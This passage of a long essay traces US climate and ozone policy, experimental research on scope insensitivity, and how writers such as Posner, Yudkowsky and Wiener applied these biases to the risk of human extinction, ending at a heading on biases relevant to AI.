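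Historians disagree about why the Academy's report was so calm. In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that its chairman, the physicist William Nierenberg, played down the concerns of the committee's scientists and favoured its economists. Nierenberg's son and his colleagues replied that the whole committee endorsed the conclusions and that most outside reviewers found them balanced. The son, who was the lead author, has an obvious interest in the dispute, but they quote minutes and letters in support. The committee did warn that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined."

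The Reagan administration's treatment of research is harder to defend. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if someone is collecting it. In mid-1981 the administration abruptly closed the main federal programme on the effects of carbon dioxide, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate change in the 70s*. The following year, at a hearing co-chaired by Al Gore, the House Science and Technology Committee questioned Energy Department officials about changes to the department's carbon dioxide research. The administration had not abandoned the subject, since it paid for the Academy's study. But research cost very little compared with replacing coal, so the expense of cutting emissions cannot explain why the administration closed the programme.

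### From Hansen's testimony to the climate convention

Congress began to take more interest in the mid-1980s, by which time warming had resumed. According to the American Institute of Physics, 1980, 1981 and 1983 were each hotter than any earlier year in the reliable records. After hearings in June 1986, senators asked the EPA for two studies of climate change, in a letter reprinted in the EPA's 1989 report.

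On June 23, 1988, during a severe drought, on a very hot day in Washington, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen testified to the Senate energy committee. He said the world was about 0.4°C warmer than its average for 1951 to 1980, roughly three times the usual variation between years. He was 99% confident that this was a real warming trend rather than chance, and he attributed it with high confidence to the greenhouse effect. Many climate scientists agreed that warming was coming but thought he went too far in saying the greenhouse effect was already detectable.

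The testimony made front pages, and senators soon introduced bills to cut emissions. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Later that year governments set up the IPCC. Once Bush was in office, his administration split. William Reilly, head of the EPA, wanted the United States to lead on a treaty, while John Sununu, the White House chief of staff and an engineer by training, distrusted the climate models and feared the economic cost. At a ministerial conference in the Dutch town of Noordwijk in November 1989, the United States helped block a commitment to freeze emissions by 2000. Bush did increase spending on climate research.

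In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, whose stated goal was to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. They agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But at American insistence, the treaty set no binding limits on emissions. Richer countries accepted what the Clinton White House later described as a "non-binding aim" of returning emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. President George H. W. Bush signed the convention, and the Senate approved it within months. US greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 were about 14% higher than in 1990.

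### Weber's argument about worry

The psychologist Elke Weber offered an explanation for such weak responses in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She distinguished a quick, emotional way of judging danger, which depends heavily on personal experience, from a slow, analytic one, which relies on descriptions such as statistics. Weber argued that worry moves people to take precautions, and that it comes mainly from emotional judgment. Most people knew climate change only from descriptions, so they could accept that it was dangerous without feeling alarmed. Those who relied on experience would also tend to underestimate the danger, much as students in the sampling experiments neglected losses they had rarely seen.

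Weber saw limits to simply frightening people. She suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about one danger displaces concern about another. She had also found that Illinois farmers who worried about the climate tended to make one change, for example to their farming methods, and then stop, as if that had relieved the worry. The finite pool idea has had mixed support. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British people before and during the Covid-19 pandemic and found no fall in their concern about climate change.

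Some of the American record fits Weber's account. Interest rose sharply in the hot, dry summer of 1988, although the theory had changed little since Charney. Carter's priorities fit it too. He proposed to spend $88 billion on protection against oil shortages, which he and his voters had experienced, and far less on a climate threat that they knew only from reports. However, the oil crisis was also harming the economy and could lose him an election, so a politician with no psychological bias might have made the same choice. Well before Weber, the preface to *Greenhouse Effect and Sea Level Rise*, a study from the 1980s, gave both explanations, observing that the costs of action arouse organised opposition while distant dangers lack the immediacy to win support.

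The officials gave varied reasons. Sununu and some of Reagan's officials doubted the science or thought others had exaggerated it. Press accepted that the danger might be catastrophic but still considered limits premature. Schlesinger objected that the policy implications were uncertain. In 1983 the EPA's analysts forecast severe warming but found no feasible way to stop it. None of these people had overlooked the warning. Their memos record their arguments but not how they felt, so they can't show whether greater alarm would have changed anyone's mind. Officials may also give respectable reasons for not doing something they were already reluctant to do.

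### Costs, interests and other countries

Cost was the most obvious reason to hesitate. Fossil fuels supplied most US energy, and in the 1980s solar power was far too expensive to replace them. In 1990 the economists Alan Manne and Richard Richels estimated that cutting US carbon dioxide emissions by 20% would cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion over the following century. Such figures justify caution about deep cuts but not inaction, since small cuts are usually much cheaper per tonne. In a 1992 paper in *Science*, William Nordhaus, an economist who had served on the Academy's committee, weighed the costs against the expected damage and still favoured a modest carbon tax, which would make emissions about 10% lower than they would otherwise have been.

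Coal, oil and car companies had a direct interest in delay. In 1989 they and other businesses formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits and publicised doubts about the science. That year the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, published a sceptical report that attracted attention in the White House. These campaigns probably helped weaken the 1992 treaty. They cannot explain much of what Johnson or Carter did, because organised opposition on this scale began only in 1989. Before then, economic interests probably influenced policy more simply, through coal-mining states and the jobs that depended on cheap energy.

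A country's climate policy also depends on what other countries do. Suppose a cut in US emissions costs $40 billion and prevents $100 billion of damage worldwide, a quarter of it in the United States. The world gains $60 billion, but the United States loses $15 billion unless other countries also make cuts. A government could therefore understand the risk perfectly and still refuse to act alone. The US Senate made this condition explicit in 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries without also setting them for developing ones.

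Responsibility within the government was also divided. Climate scientists were too few and too disorganised to win a unified national research programme, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), and their funding was split among several agencies. No single department would have had to answer for a failure that appeared 40 years later.

### Why governments acted on ozone

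During the same period, governments acted firmly on another unfamiliar danger in the atmosphere. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up into the stratosphere, break apart and destroy ozone there. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely.

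Governments acted on ozone before most of the harm occurred. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated continued growth in CFC use and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. Scientists had not settled the matter by 1987 either. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) describes how industry representatives and other sceptics denied that ozone depletion was real or serious, or blamed volcanoes. Governments faced uncertainty and organised doubt over ozone too, so neither is enough to explain their weaker response on climate.

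The economics of limiting CFCs were very different from those of limiting fossil fuels. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of them. DuPont had worked on substitutes in the 1970s, resumed the work in 1986 and then supported international limits. A company that expected to sell the replacements had less to lose from a treaty, especially one that bound its competitors. The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and it restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

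In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of the costs and benefits of addressing the two problems. The EPA had calculated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits to Americans would have been about $1.4 trillion. Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits. Both sets of figures depend on contestable assumptions, such as how much weight to give people living a century from now, but the gap is so large that moderate changes to the assumptions would not close it.

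The discovery of the ozone hole probably helped, though less directly than people often think. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded similarly low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. The hole made a largely theoretical danger vivid. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that it had little direct influence on the talks, because scientists could not yet say what had caused it. Firm evidence that CFCs were responsible came just after the signing.

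The ozone treaty is evidence against the view that officials cannot act on a danger they know only from description. Reagan's administration dismissed the EPA's climate report as alarmist in 1983, then signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer in 1987. Its members had presumably not become better at imagining distant dangers. A simpler explanation is that the ozone remedy was cheap and would greatly benefit the country. Psychology may still have contributed, because ozone loss increases the risk of skin cancer. People already feared cancer, and doctors had removed skin cancers from Reagan's nose. Two cases are too few to separate the economic influences from the psychological ones.

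### US climate policy in 2026

The US government has since withdrawn from much of what it agreed to after 1992. In July 2025 Congress cut short many of the tax credits for wind power, solar power and electric cars that it had passed three years earlier. In January 2026 President Trump, who has grouped climate and AI warnings together as hoaxes, ordered the US to withdraw from the 1992 convention. The US exit from the 2015 Paris Agreement took effect the same month. In February the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars and trucks. Several states and environmental groups challenged that decision in court.

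## 1986 to 2007: Experiments on insensitivity to scale

The EPA's estimate of the Montreal Protocol's benefits rose with the number of cancer deaths the treaty would prevent. People who judge a danger without calculating may not give the number of deaths the same weight. From the 1980s, economists and psychologists tested how much people's concern, or their willingness to pay, rises with the size of a harm. The finding that it barely rises, called scope insensitivity, would matter most for the largest dangers, because an official could believe a warning completely and still underestimate the stakes by a factor of thousands.

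### Surveys and the Exxon Valdez

Much of the evidence comes from contingent valuation, a survey method for putting a price on things that nobody sells. Interviewers describe a programme, such as cleaning up a river, and explain how households would pay for it. They then ask respondents for the most they would pay, or whether they would pay a stated amount. Researchers multiply the average answer by the number of households to estimate the total value. The method can also capture "nonuse value", such as what a wild coast is worth to people who will never visit it.

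Nonuse value became a legal issue in 1989. On March 24 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. That year a federal appeals court let governments claim for lost nonuse value in more circumstances, provided they could measure it reliably. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), written for Alaska's attorney general, used a survey to estimate the loss from the spill at about $2.8 billion. Exxon hired its own economists to test whether such surveys were reliable. It settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million in 1991, but the argument over the surveys continued.

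In a comment published in 1986, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than to protect those in Muskoka alone, a small part of the province. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that the figure for the whole province was about 50% higher, which is more than "slightly" but still a small increase for so many more lakes.

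The best-known test came from Exxon's team. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) questioned 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Respondents read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil and that wire-net covers would keep them out. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. After the researchers removed protest answers and extreme amounts, the groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88 on average. The median was $25 in all three groups. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

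### A single measure of sensitivity

These results are easier to compare if the value people place on saving N lives, or N birds, follows the formula

V = k × N^a

where k is a constant. If people care in proportion to the number, a equals 1, and saving ten times as many lives is worth ten times as much. If the number makes no difference, a equals 0. Two payments, V₁ and V₂, for two quantities, N₁ and N₂, are enough to calculate it:

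a = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(N₂ / N₁)

Payment rose by a factor of 1.1 while the number of birds rose by a factor of 100, so a is about 0.02. Answers varied so much within each group that the true value of a could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.10, but all of these values are far below 1.

A more careful survey found more sensitivity to scale. *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks* (Carson and Mitchell, 2000) reported 237 interviews in Herrin, a small town in Illinois, about chemicals that form when drinking water is chlorinated and that slightly raise the risk of cancer. Interviewers spent about half an hour with each person. They used a "risk ladder", a chart that placed the danger beside familiar ones, and expressed the danger as a number of cigarettes smoked over a lifetime. Each respondent then valued three reductions in risk. One group valued its smallest reduction, 0.04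 deaths a year per 100,000 people, at an average of $3.78 a year per household. The other group valued its smallest reduction, 2.43 deaths, at $15.23.

The risk reduction was about 61 times larger and the payment four times larger, so the exponent *a* is about 0.34. Popular accounts often describe a 600-fold rise in risk, which would make *a* about 0.22, but they start from 0.004 deaths, while the study's table gives 0.04. Across all six reductions, Carson and Mitchell's fitted curves gave values of *a* between 0.36 and 0.63, depending on how the two researchers treated extreme answers and the position of each option on the list.

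A reduction's position on the list clearly affected how much people offered for it. The first group offered $23.73 for a reduction of 1.33 deaths, the largest it considered, which was more than the second group offered for 2.43 deaths, the smallest on its list. Carson and Mitchell thought that some people had answered strategically, overstating the value of the biggest programme to encourage the town to build it. Respondents may equally have judged each option by its rank among the three they saw.

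### Why payments need not be proportional

If concern were strictly proportional to the number of birds, someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would pay $8,000 to save 200,000. Few households could afford that, so a value of *a* below 1 is not in itself an error. Economic theory requires only that people not pay less for more of something they want. As Carson points out, working out how much more they should pay requires further assumptions about their preferences.

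Respondents may also care about something other than the number saved. The bird questionnaire described the three quantities as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cared about the survival of the species rather than individual birds could reasonably consider all three trivial. Others doubt that a very large programme would work. In a survey about preserving Kentucky's horse farms, people offered less to save all of them than to save 75%, probably because they found the complete plan implausible. Such answers reflect reasonable doubt about the plan and may be a poor measure of how much people value the outcome.

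These explanations are weaker for the drinking water results. The highest average payment was about $44 a year, so tight budgets can hardly explain the pattern. Carson and Mitchell acknowledge that when changes in risk are small, standard theory predicts payments that rise almost in proportion to them. They also calculated the value of one life implied by the answers. In one version of their estimates, it fell from $3.5 million for the smallest reduction in risk to $113,000 for the largest (in 1985 dollars). A government that used those figures to set its budget would spend about 30 times as much to prevent a death through the smallest programme as through the largest.

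A government has less reason than a household to let its valuation flatten in this way. It can spread the cost over millions of taxpayers, and the hundred-thousandth person it saves has as much to lose as the first. Its limited budget is a reason to save as many lives per dollar as possible, which requires counting each life equally. US agencies generally do this in their formal assessments of safety regulations, where they multiply the expected number of deaths prevented by a standard value. Some arguments for departing from proportion support giving each life more weight as the death toll rises. A disaster that killed half a country's population would also destroy hospitals, farms and government, so it could be more than twice as bad as one that killed a quarter.

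In the earlier cost-loss example, making the loss 1,000 times larger lowered the threshold for acting from 0.5% to 0.0005%. An official whose concern grew with an exponent a of 0.34 would treat the loss as only about ten times larger, and so would wait for a probability of about 0.05%. Even an official who judged the probability perfectly would then be using a threshold roughly 100 times too high.

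### Pictures, proportions and fading feelings

Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade offered one explanation in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999), arguing that a question about 2,000 or 200,000 birds calls up the same picture, perhaps a single exhausted bird soaked in oil. People express in dollars how upsetting they find the picture. The number is not part of the picture, so it has little effect. This account fits the bird study well but the drinking-water study less well, since payments there rose substantially and a tiny risk of cancer offers no obvious picture.

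In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), the psychologists Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues suggested that people judge lives saved as a share of the lives at risk. They compared this to perception, where a candle noticeably brightens a dark room but hardly affects a sunlit one. Saving 1,000 lives may likewise seem to matter less in a larger disaster. In their first study, 54 students considered clean-water programmes that would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save them in a camp of 11,000 people than in one of 250,000, while 14% preferred the larger camp and 42% had no preference.

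In the second study, students decided whether to send a plane carrying water-purification equipment that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. The researchers had excluded students who thought the plane would save more people in the small camps.

In a third study, 165 students stated how many lives a $10 million medical treatment would have to save to deserve funding. Most required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. Their median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Yet when the same students saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, only about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved. The most common ranking was by the number saved.

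Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues held that "a life is a life", so they counted the preference for the smaller camp as a bias, since the same number of people would survive either way. The students may have had practical reasons, such as the risk of riots or reinfection in a crowded camp, but few mentioned them. The finding differs from the bird result, because raising the number of birds from 2,000 to 200,000 also multiplied the share saved by 100, and a person who judged purely by share should have paid far more. Judging by share would mislead officials mainly when a precaution saves many people but leaves most of a vast danger in place.

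The refugee-camp result has not replicated well. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tried three times to reproduce the first study, and each time people favoured the larger camp, the opposite of the original result. Their paper also covered the second study, and FORRT's entry on *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* records the overall outcome as mixed.

Paul Slovic offered an explanation based more on emotion in *"If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act"* (2007), an article about the world's weak responses to genocide. He argued that numbers alone evoke little feeling, and that sympathy can start to fade with the second victim. One of his main examples was an experiment he had run with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein. People who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 to a charity after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, but $1.14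 after reading statistics about millions of hungry Africans. Those who received both the story and the statistics gave $1.43. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2014) discusses the more extreme possibility of "compassion collapse", in which concern falls as the number of victims grows. In the formula, *a* would then be negative.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than its fame suggests. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found that describing one identified victim increased giving, but the average correlation was only 0.05. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded from two studies that, where an identified victim does attract more help, the most important reason is that rescuers can save a high proportion of those at risk, often one out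 of one, so the vivid story may not be the cause.

Memory may also contribute. An article from the British Academy suggests that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill few people, so differences between small tolls stand out more than differences between large ones. If so, officials might see a catastrophe that would kill a billion people as hardly worse than one that would kill ten million, because both exceed almost anything that most of them can remember.

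### Detecting scale is not the same as being sensitive to it

In 1993 a panel of social scientists led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government on contingent valuation. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) required surveys to show an adequate response to the size of the damage. Researchers began to run "scope tests", in which separate groups value different quantities of the same thing. A survey usually passes if the group offered more is willing to pay significantly more.

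Carson argued that answers to well-designed surveys are usually sensitive to scale. He listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups had valued different quantities and those asked about the larger quantity had offered significantly more money. He blamed most failures on small samples, vague descriptions, and interviews by telephone or in shopping malls, where people give the questions little attention. But he accepted the bird study as evidence of insensitivity, though he gave little weight to a quick mall survey. Researchers on both sides had worked for parties to the Exxon case, so both sides had an interest in the dispute.

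The two sides sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Peter Diamond and colleagues, also funded by Exxon, asked people to value three wilderness areas of different sizes and found no significant difference. Carson and Nicholas Flores reanalysed the answers using the order of the sizes and found that payments rose with area. In the same survey, people offered an average of $28.54 to protect one large area and $78.90 to protect all 57, which covered about ten times as much land. In another Exxon-funded study, Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. They found no significant effect, but Carson found one by using the logarithm of the payments and testing only for an increase.

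A significant result shows only that a is probably above zero. In the surveys that passed, a can still be far below 1, as the figures below show.

| Comparison | Increase in scale | Increase in payment | Value of a |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Birds, shopping malls | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Birds, thinking aloud, six highest answers removed | 100 times | 1.6 times | 0.10 |
| Drinking water, smallest reduction offered to each group | 61 times | 4.0 times | 0.34 |
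| Wilderness, one area and all 57 | about 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 |
| Drinking water, smallest and largest reductions | 223 times | 11.7 times | 0.45 |

The members of the government's panel made a similar point in 1994, explaining that by an "adequate" response they had meant more than a detectable one, and that "plausible" would have been a better word. In 2012 Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train reviewed 109 studies with scope tests. A little over a third passed, about one in seven failed, and the rest had mixed results. The reviewers objected that even a pass did little to show whether the response was large enough. In 2016 the economist John Whitehead proposed that researchers report the elasticity (a) alongside the significance test. This seems sensible, although it does not settle which values are plausible for a household with many other expenses.

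Some insensitivity comes from motives that have little to do with the size of the programme. Nunes and Schokkaert (2001) used attitude questions to estimate how much of each person's offer came from "warm glow", the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. The original offers failed the scope test, but the amounts that remained after subtracting the warm glow passed it.

The way a survey presents numbers can matter even more. Carson and Mitchell describe an experiment by Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham that compared three ways of showing people a small risk. Payments hardly responded to the size of the risk with one method, but rose almost in proportion to it with another. Presentation also affected judgements of past wars in a study that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues summarise. When people saw total deaths, their sense of a war's death toll grew with an exponent a of only 0.32,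 so nine times as many deaths seemed about twice as bad. When they saw the same tolls as deaths per day, a rose to 0.99.

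## From 2004: The biases are applied to human extinction

From 2004, a judge, a writer on AI risk and a law professor used these findings about harms such as floods and oil spills to explain why people neglect dangers that could kill everyone. They offered no new experiments on extinction, so each had to assume that people judge it much as they judge smaller harms.

### Posner's cost-benefit argument

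Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. He concentrated on asteroid strikes, abrupt climate change, engineered germs and accidents in particle accelerators. A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) was disappointed that he said little about AI. Posner argued that people struggle to take a danger seriously when there is no record of it happening. In a talk summarised in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), he called this the "imagination cost" and said such hazards were "too weird for most people to take seriously".

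Posner's remedy was to calculate whether a precaution was worth its cost, a method the law professor Jonathan Wiener explained in a 2005 review of the book. Posner valued each life at only $50,000, when US agencies used about $7 million, to show that his conclusion held even under an unfavourable assumption. He counted the 6 billion people then alive and, arbitrarily, 6 billion more in future generations, which made extinction a loss of $600 trillion. By the cost-loss rule, a $10 billion precaution that removed such a danger would be worth buying if the probability exceeded one in 60,000. Counting only living people, at $7 million each, the threshold would be about one in 4 million.

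With thresholds this low, the argument depends almost entirely on the probability, which Posner often could not supply. In his review, *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), Baruch Fischhoff, who ran the hindsight experiments, called this the argument's weakest link. He asked how anyone can know that society is doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how big they are. He also complained that Posner gave equal weight to psychological sources of very different quality. Wiener pointed out that people sometimes exaggerate rare, dreaded risks and neglect routine ones, which complicates the claim that they ignore unlikely disasters.

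In *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008), Posner noted that the US Army Corps of Engineers had put the annual chance of the New Orleans flood at 0.33%, or almost 10% over 30 years. This estimate makes the failure to prepare easier to criticise, but the example also weakens his psychological explanation. A flood in New Orleans isn't weird, so something other than a failure of imagination must have contributed.

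### From flood plains to the end of humanity

Yudkowsky made the psychological case more fully in his 2008 chapter on global risks. He quoted Kates on flood plains and suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He took the bird survey as a sign that a rise from 10 million deaths to 100 million would hardly strengthen anyone's determination to act. He also noted that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. Extinction could happen in several ways, so someone who dismisses each one may overlook a substantial total risk.

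Each of these steps goes beyond the data. Kates's householders had seen small floods and treated them as a limit. People might treat past wars and pandemics as a similar limit when they think about extinction, but no study of flood plains could show that. The scope surveys compared numbers of birds or small changes in cancer risk, not billions of deaths. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no experimental literature yet existed on the psychology of existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He had noticed that people who would never hurt a child could hear about extinction and say that perhaps the species did not deserve to survive. He suspected that the subject triggered a different way of thinking, but called this an anecdotal observation.

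He also considered how people react to one another. In a 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. When people were alone, 75% reported it. If people in groups of three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time, but only 38% of the groups did. Calm colleagues may reassure officials in the same way, although officials usually have more time to investigate.

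Wiener named the problem in his review of Posner and developed the idea in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). In the "tragedy of the commons", people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. They can learn from the damage and agree on limits. With a rare global catastrophe, they may not get the chance to learn until it is too late. Wiener attributed neglect of these risks to three causes. The "unavailability heuristic" is the tendency to overlook what one cannot recall, and "mass numbing" is the weak emotional response to huge death tolls. The third, "underdeterrence", is a problem of incentives, since the threat of a lawsuit has little effect if the disaster would also destroy the courts.

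According to a lecture summary from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Wiener sees the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty, as the best reason to act in advance. This reason doesn't depend on the two psychological causes and would apply even to a society of perfect reasoners, because nobody can learn from their own extinction. But it doesn't help in deciding which of the many imaginable catastrophes deserve the money.

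### The absurdity heuristic

The term "absurdity heuristic" comes from Yudkowsky, who described it in a blog post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). He presented it as the opposite of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging probability by resemblance that led people to ignore the number of engineers in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. People using representativeness think an outcome is likely because it resembles what usually happens, while people using the absurdity heuristic think an outcome is unlikely or impossible because it doesn't. Yudkowsky's examples included water flowing upward and machines thinking. He suspected that people object more fiercely when an absurd claim is part of a plan or might be a trick. For example, a man who asks for your wallet and promises that a little blue man will repay you is more alarming than one who just says he saw a little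 blue man in the street.

Yudkowsky stated all this conditionally and cited no experiment that tested it. The nearest laboratory evidence concerns belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked students whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. Students accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones, such as "some cigarettes are not addictive". The students had been told to take the premises as true. Officials can't assume that, and may reasonably treat a bizarre conclusion as a sign that one of the premises is wrong.

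Rejecting outlandish claims usually works because most of them are false. An official who investigated every perpetual motion machine and prophecy of doom would have little time for anything else. This shortcut needs no expertise and offers some protection against fraud. *Absurdity heuristic*, an entry on the reasoning website LessWrong, describes the shortcut as normally very useful for detecting nonsense.

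Yudkowsky thought it had still performed terribly as a guide to the long-term future, worse than saying "I don't know". A commenter on the post replied that Yudkowsky was remembering the absurd predictions that had come true and forgetting the rest. A simple calculation suggests that both were partly right. Suppose one in ten outlandish predictions comes true, and forecasters are scored by the probability they gave to the actual results of ten such predictions.

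| Probability given to each prediction | Probability given to the actual results |
|---:|---:|
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.10% |
| 10% | 3.87% |
| 1% | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 0% | 0 |

A forecaster who gives each of the ten predictions a 1% chance is too sceptical but still does about nine times better than one who says "I don't know". At 0.1% the advantage disappears, and a forecaster who calls all ten impossible gets the worst possible score. The heuristic is therefore a useful reason to doubt a prediction, but using it to rule one out is dangerous. It also works better on single predictions than on many at once. If 100 independent predictions each have a 5% chance of coming true, betting against any one of them is sensible, but betting that all will fail is foolish.

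Yudkowsky described three situations in which the heuristic becomes a bias. The first is when people know the underlying laws well enough to calculate the answer. A helium balloon rises although most objects fall, and anyone who understands buoyancy can work out how fast. In 1913 US prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud. They dismissed as absurd his claim that radio would soon carry voices across the Atlantic, but engineers did it two years later. The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted two of his associates.

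In the second situation, people ignore good statistical or other abstract evidence because it conflicts with a simple rule. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of someone who rejects evolution without further thought because it seems obvious to them that monkeys cannot turn into humans. In the third, the rule stops working, as rules about everyday life tend to over 50 years or so. Even then, not everything is possible. Yudkowsky observed that none of the surprises of the 20th century had broken the law of conservation of energy.

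Warnings that AI could cause extinction fit the third situation best. No accepted theory lets anyone calculate the danger as they could the lift of a balloon, and expert estimates are judgements rather than measurements. The strangeness of the claim is therefore weak evidence against it, and no existing calculation completely overrides that evidence.

Experts can be too dismissive in their own field. When Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear fission might produce a chain reaction, the physicist Enrico Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi, when pressed, put the chance at about 10%. Another physicist, Isidor Rabi, objected that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi's estimate was reasonable, but he was wrong to treat it as a reason to ignore the question, as applying the cost-loss rule would have shown.

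### How people judge extinction

Researchers began to test some of these ideas directly in 2019. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because only extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Schubert and colleagues described this judgment as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

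They put the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, randomly assigning each person to one of five versions.

| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---:|---:|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
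| Kills people, and survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people were thinking of the immediate victims and tended to overlook the long term. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% of those who ranked the outcomes as expected judged extinction uniquely bad even without a reminder.

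The majority answer does not clearly reflect a bias. In a world of 8 billion people, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only people alive today should choose the first. Whether to count people who might never be born is a moral question that probability theory cannot settle. The majority view would not justify inaction. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and respondents on average rated funding its prevention as more important than funding areas such as education and health care.

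That enthusiasm faded when people had to choose between specific goals. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another survey, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, close to the 6% median among 80 specialists in an earlier study. The median Chinese respondent said 15%. These answers are evidence against the idea that people neglect extinction because they think it is too unlikely. However, many people struggle with small percentages, and a differently worded survey had found that only about 3% expected extinction within 100 years.

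The median American in that survey also said that extinction would need a 30% chance this century to deserve the highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants about a threat to a city of one million, to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, as expected if people had been insensitive to scope, but did not significantly change how they ranked extinction against other problems. Teaching people to multiply probabilities by consequences did not change their priorities either. Correcting a bias may therefore do little to change what people want governments to do, perhaps because they care more about people who are suffering now.

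### Choosing biases that might matter for AI

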